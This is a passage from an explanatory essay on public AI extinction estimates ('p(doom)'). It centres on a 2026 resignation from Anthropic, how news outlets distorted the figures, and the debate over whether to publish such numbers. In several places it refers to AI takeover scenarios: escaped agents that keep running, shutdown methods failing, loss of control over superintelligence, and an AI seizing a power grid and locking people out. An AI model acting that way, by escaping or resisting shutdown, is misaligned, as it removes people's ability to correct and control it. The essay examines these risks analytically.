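The model gives a reason to choose questions about people's ability to correct AI over questions about total damage. Researchers could measure, for example, how long an escaped agent keeps running, or whether a method for shutting agents down still works on the next generation of AI models. AIRO's separate forecasts for incidents involving misaligned AI are closer to such questions than its forecasts of cyberattacks in general. Someone who expects AI to take over and someone who expects only accidents might agree about next year's cybercrime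 losses but disagree about whether shutdown methods will keep working.

Some of LEAP's forecasters expected smaller disasters to lead governments to require protections before AI could kill a tenth of humanity, while others were less confident. In the model, such protections would bring k back down after each serious incident. People can check this by recording what governments and developers change after every incident and whether the same kind of failure happens again.

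## Who publishes a number and who declines

In September 2026, a reply on X made p(doom) widely discussed. People who disagreed about whether the number means anything had to decide what to say in public. Some gave a figure and others warned of extinction without one, depending largely on what they thought such a probability could be based on.

### The two posts

On Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic, after three years of training AI models there and at OpenAI. He wrote that people who build AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Fox LA's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* quotes his thread at length, but the extracts contain no percentage, and his sentence about the end of the decade describes what other people think is possible.

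Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and added his own estimate: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. In a follow-up post he called the risk from present models low. He worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

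Coxon's deadline was the end of 2029 or 2030, depending on how one counts decades, while Hubinger's was September 2036. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that Hubinger gave a personal estimate, not a company forecast or a measurement.

Coxon gave his own percentage three days later. According to TMZ's *A.I. Researcher Jacob Coxon Reveals When Robots Could Wipe Out the Human Race* (2026), he put the chance of human extinction in the next ten years at 10% if AI companies don't get things in check. This is TMZ's paraphrase, so he may have meant that the 10% depends on what the companies do, or he may have given an overall estimate and then a general warning.

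### How the figure changed in the news

Some journalists had attributed a percentage to Coxon before he went on TMZ. Chen (2026) appeared the day before under the headline *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, although the article correctly attributes the estimate and its ten-year deadline to Hubinger. HotHardware's headline, *Anthropic Safety Researcher Quits, Warns AI Could Kill All Humans By 2036*, uses Hubinger's deadline but gives no percentage. The Irish Times asked why anyone would pay into a pension when there was a more than 10% chance that everyone would be killed before the next football World Cup, in 2030. The Canadian newspaper L'Express wrote that Coxon was convinced of a 10% probability within ten years.

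| Where it appeared | Whose estimate | Chance of extinction | Deadline | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger's post | Hubinger | Over 10% | September 2036 | None stated |
| TMZ | Coxon | 10% | September 2036 | If AI companies don't get things in check |
| Chen's headline | Coxon | 10% | 2030 | None stated |
| HotHardware's headline | The researcher who quit | "Could" | 2036 | None stated |
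| L'Express | Coxon | 10% | Ten years | None stated |
| The Irish Times | A "whistleblower" at Anthropic | Over 10% | 2030 | None stated |

The Irish Times seems to have combined Hubinger's percentage with Coxon's date. If the risk is 10% over ten years and the same every year, it is about 4% by the 2030 World Cup. Hubinger's figure for 2030 might be even lower, because he is worried about systems that nobody has built yet. If the risk were instead 10% by the World Cup, it would be about 24% over the ten years.

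L'Express attributed the figure to the right person, at least after the TMZ interview, but left out the condition, which could matter as much as the date. If Coxon's estimate applied only if companies failed to get things in check, and he thought there was an even chance that they would succeed and so remove the danger, his overall estimate would be 5%.

Comparisons with other estimates can hide differences too. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, calls Hubinger's figure close to the 10% median that AI researchers gave in a 2022 survey when asked about losing control of AI. But the survey question had no deadline and also covered permanent, severe disempowerment. Hubinger made a much stronger claim by giving at least the same probability to a worse outcome within ten years.

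Some readers treated one employee's estimate as a statement by the company. The computer scientist Cal Newport titled his response *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*.

### Figures with a disclaimer

Hinton gives figures while saying that nobody has a good way to reach them. On 9 September, when the BBC programme *Newsnight* asked him about Hubinger's estimate, he called 10% not unreasonable and admitted that nobody can estimate the risk sensibly. NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* reports that he also said it would be "very foolish" to assume that the risk was as low as 1%.

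These remarks are hard to reconcile. If nobody can give a sensible estimate, Hinton needs a reason for thinking that 1% is foolish and 10% isn't. His reason was that humanity has never before created beings that may soon be smarter than it is. Low estimators could reply that this novelty makes every figure less reliable, including 10%. Hinton's answer is stronger with an account of how such beings would kill everyone, and he went on to give part of one, mentioning engineered viruses and cyberattacks.

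He has given similar warnings about his other estimates. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* describes an interview in which he put the chance of catastrophic harm within 20 years at 20% and said that such numbers are "all just gut feelings". A constant risk of 10% a decade comes to 19% over 20 years, so the two estimates are consistent if he meant the same event both times, though catastrophic harm needn't mean extinction.

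In October, Hinton explained why he gives numbers, after Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, complained that Hinton's estimate was based on neither science nor research. 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), a Chinese account of Hinton's interview with the *Guardian*, reports that he repeated a figure of 10–20% for extinction in the coming decades. He said he wanted to convey that something extremely serious might really happen, not to make a prediction. He compared it to being told that a car has a 10% chance of rolling over, in which case nobody would get in.

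Hinton concedes much of Huang's point by not claiming that his 10–20% figure is a scientific result. Nobody would get into a car with a 30% chance of rolling over either, so someone who only wants to convey seriousness could just as well say 30%. Anyone who averages Hinton's figure with estimates from a forecasting tournament may therefore be averaging a warning with attempts at prediction.

Listeners can also ignore the disclaimer. When *Newsnight* presenter Victoria Derbyshire repeated back to Hinton that 10% didn't seem unreasonable, he said yes, and she replied, "Wow... oh my God." NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* reproduces the programme's post on X, which began with that exchange rather than his remark that nobody knows how to make the estimate.

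### Reasons for declining

Neel Nanda declined to give his p(doom) when an interviewer asked for it, and *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* quotes his reasons. He wasn't particularly confident in his answer, and he thought the habit of asking people for off-the-cuff numbers "falsely implies that they matter more than they do".

Nanda's first reason suggests that he had an answer in mind, and he didn't call the question meaningless. He could have addressed that reason by giving a range or saying that his confidence was low. His second reason would apply even to someone with a well-calibrated estimate. A commenter on the same discussion explained a similar reluctance by comparing a probability to the last sentence of an essay, which sums up what the writer thinks but, read alone, tells the reader very little about how the writer got there.

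Jake Gold, a software engineer, argues in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (2026) that the public hears "10%" from the head of alignment science at Anthropic and assumes it is an expert estimate based on evidence. He says no such evidence exists, because there are no past cases. Gold accepts that AI poses serious risks and that probabilities can help people compare and update their beliefs. But he wants people at AI companies to explain how things could go wrong and leave out the number.

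Gold's position resembles Narayanan and Kapoor's, but in their 2026 preface they object to governments relying on p(doom), while Gold objects to employees publishing it at all. Gold adds that Hubinger graduated in 2019 and that neither Hubinger nor Coxon has ten years of professional experience. Their inexperience is a reason to doubt their judgement about complex systems, but it applies just as much to warnings without numbers. If Hubinger doesn't know enough to say "over 10%", it is unclear why the public should listen when he says that AI "could" kill everyone.

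Others warned of the danger in September without giving a figure. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction or something similarly bad, perhaps within a few years. Nolan reports that Marks said he was posting in a personal capacity. Paul Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board, wrote that he expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without more robust alignment. He added that "most people could die" if that happened, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

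Christiano published several percentages in 2023, so he has no general objection to them. His statement in September included the condition under which he expects the loss of control, which his 50% estimate did not. But readers couldn't tell from "could die" whether he thought deaths on that scale were likely.

People can also act on the risk before settling on a figure. The mathematician Timothy Gowers joined the advisory panel of a new safety institute because he didn't know how worried to be. Its founder, Jacob Tsimerman, won a Fields Medal in 2026 and then gave up mathematical research to work on AI safety. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) justifies the work using a change in the probability of extinction rather than the probability itself. He writes that if mathematicians could reduce the risk by 0.1%, they would save more than eight million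 lives on average.

That is correct if he means a tenth of a percentage point, but then the risk must be at least 0.1% to begin with, which is more than ten times LeCun's estimate. If he means a thousandth of the existing risk, the figure is about 800,000 lives if p(doom) is 10% and about 8,000 if it is 0.1%. So a donor comparing the institute with other causes would still need a rough idea of the overall risk.

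### Statements and reports without a number

Many of the best-known experts signed a warning that gives no probability. The Statement on AI Risk, which the Center for AI Safety published in May 2023, is a single sentence calling for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included Hinton, Bengio, Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

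Someone who thinks the risk is 1% could sign that sentence as readily as someone who thinks it is 50%, so it could show that many experts were worried, but not how worried they were. The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war does give readers a rough sense of scale, which the phrase "serious risk" would not.

Companies also tend to describe the risk in words rather than numbers. Anthropic's August 2026 risk assessment, quoted in International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds AI*, describes a low risk that highly capable AI could automate research in a way that leads to catastrophic harm. Anthropic added that it was "less confident in this assessment" than before.

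Anthropic's August assessment of a low risk covers its own models, which researchers can test, while Hubinger's September figure of over 10% covers superintelligence that doesn't exist yet. The two are therefore compatible, and Hubinger cited the company's assessment himself. The International AI Safety Report's finding that AI can't yet cause a loss of control was also about current systems, so neither it nor Anthropic's assessment covers the next ten years.

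Anthropic and OpenAI are preparing to sell shares to the public, and Nolan notes that they will have to disclose their risks to investors, perhaps including existential ones. Companies normally list such risks without probabilities, so the disclosures may not show how likely Anthropic and OpenAI think each one is.

Some academic work on extinction also leaves the probability out. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) examine how a failure involving AI might spread, defeat attempts to stop it and prevent recovery. They state that they don't estimate the probability of extinction, and they argue that each step needs its own evidence. For example, research showing that AI systems misinterpret their goals supports the first step, but provides little evidence about whether scattered groups of people would survive the disaster that followed.

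Sienicki and Sienicki decline to produce a number because the evidence is weak, which avoids giving readers a figure that they might quote without its assumptions. Carlsmith also had weak evidence in 2021, but he took it as a reason to state his assumptions one at a time, and he gave a probability for every step of his argument. This lets readers see which assumptions matter most and change them.

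### Why 10% alarms some people and reassures others

Lina Khan gave her p(doom) of 15% as a sign of optimism, while Hubinger's lower limit of 10% alarmed much of the public. The two figures may refer to different events or periods, but most listeners wouldn't have known that, so it probably doesn't explain the difference in tone.

People's reactions to a figure may depend on what they expected. Someone who spends time among researchers who say 50% can find 15% encouraging, while someone who has never considered that AI might kill everyone will find 10% horrifying. Axios reports that inside an AI company, a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for great uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. People outside the company compare the figure with the risks they accept from aeroplanes and medicines. Axios likens it to Boeing's head of safety announcing before take-off that the next generation of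 aircraft has a one in ten chance of catastrophe.

The Irish Times used the figure both ways in one article. It began with its joke about pensions and ended by telling readers not to be downbeat, because the odds of humans still existing in 2030 were almost 90%.

### Do the numbers distract people?

Harford asks whether the "ritual exchange" of p(doom) estimates is a good way to start serious conversations about AI or to avoid them. He points out that people often make predictions as small talk, or to gain attention or a reputation, and that focusing on AI may distract people from nuclear war, pandemics and climate change.

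He also gives the example of planners at a large mainframe maker who carefully forecast world demand for computing power but didn't think seriously about what kind of machines would supply it. Even a perfect forecast of demand wouldn't have helped them foresee laptops and games consoles. Similarly, a p(doom) doesn't show a minister which danger to prepare for, a complaint Yudkowsky also makes.

After her exclamation on *Newsnight*, however, Derbyshire asked Hinton how AI could pose such a threat. He said it could cause chaos by designing viruses, attacking computer systems or just talking to people, and that researchers need to work out how to design AI that won't want to harm us. One interview can't show what usually happens, but this one shows that a figure can prompt the questions Harford wants people to ask.

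Josh Marshall, the founder of the political site Talking Points Memo, thinks extinction is the wrong place to start, even if the risk is real. He would rather people consider something they can picture, such as an AI system taking over the electrical grid in the Pacific Northwest and locking everyone else out. He compares putting probabilities on extinction to a late-night dorm-room argument, and traces the habit to Silicon Valley investors, who are used to unlikely but enormous outcomes because they fund ten improbable companies knowing that one might make a fortune.

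The origin of a habit doesn't show that the estimates are wrong. Marshall's stronger objection, which he shares with Gary Marcus, is that most of the AI researchers who expect doom know very little about the fields in which they imagine it starting. Someone who thinks AI will kill everyone with a virus needs to judge how viruses spread and how governments respond, and training language models doesn't teach that. But Marshall doesn't dismiss the insiders' warnings entirely. He thinks those speaking in good faith show that companies are rapidly building systems that often do things their makers didn't intend.

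Véliz fears that the forecasts do harm. She told The Irish Times that people who panic about them may become paralysed or hand more power to those who don't deserve it in exchange for a promise of safety. Panic could have these effects whether the risk is high or low. But if the danger is real, people who hear nothing about it may also leave too much power with the companies creating it.

### Publicity, and what silence hides

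Véliz also suspects that some of the forecasters are partly doing marketing. International Business Times reports that the computer scientist Wendy Hall told the BBC that some of the messages could be "PR and marketing". Hubinger posted a few weeks before Anthropic planned to sell shares at a valuation of up to $2 trillion. Critics say that frightening claims make a company's products seem powerful and encourage regulations that would protect the largest firms from competition.

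Coxon had a good answer to this charge. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left Anthropic two months before any of his shares vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising its value. Hubinger still works there and can't give the same answer. But he also said publicly that the company had no plan for its hardest safety problem and was not clearly on track to find one, which would be poor publicity for a company known for safety. In any case, people can benefit from true claims, so the motive doesn't settle whether the estimate is too high.

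Silence can also mislead people about how worried insiders are. In his thread, Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" and express fear in private. Marks wrote that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that Axios journalists had spoken to dozens of people at these companies over several months and found them increasingly frightened.

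If Marks's claim is right, the public has been getting too calm a picture of what insiders believe. But the people who spoke up were not a random sample of employees, and none gave figures for how many colleagues shared their fears. An anonymous survey could check the claim by asking staff at every level the same precisely worded question, though it would not show whether their worries are justified.

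Insiders can also express concern without giving a p(doom). In July 2026, according to Nolan, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow the automation of AI research. The signatures show that concern is widespread and that the signers want action. Hubinger's figure adds a lower limit on how likely he thinks extinction is, which readers can't infer from the letter.

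### What publishing a number changes

Critics and defenders of publishing p(doom) make claims about cause and effect, but Harford, Véliz, Marshall and Gold don't measure the effects they describe, and neither does Coxon. Events in September are weak evidence for either side. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet when so many others didn't?*, points out that people had given similar warnings before. Harford isn't sure why this one got such a strong reaction, and suggests that the recent attack on Hugging Face may have made people more receptive.

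The view counts suggest that a warning can spread without a percentage. Coxon's thread had over 110 million views within about a day, while Hubinger's reply, which contained the figure, had more than 10 million, according to the BBC. But Axios reports that the warning became far more explosive after Hubinger backed it, so his reply may have sent many people to Coxon's thread. Hubinger's job may also have mattered more to the warning's spread than his figure did.

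Field's experiment with short warnings is only indirectly relevant, because it tested AI experts and wasn't designed to measure the effect of a percentage. Members of the public who had never heard of p(doom) might react very differently. To isolate the number's effect, researchers could show randomly assigned groups the same warning from the same person, with "could" in one version, "over 10%" in another, and "over 10%, but nobody knows how to estimate this" in a third. A week later, the researchers could ask people what they remembered, including the deadline and the disclaimer, and whether they had looked up how an AI catastrophe might happen.
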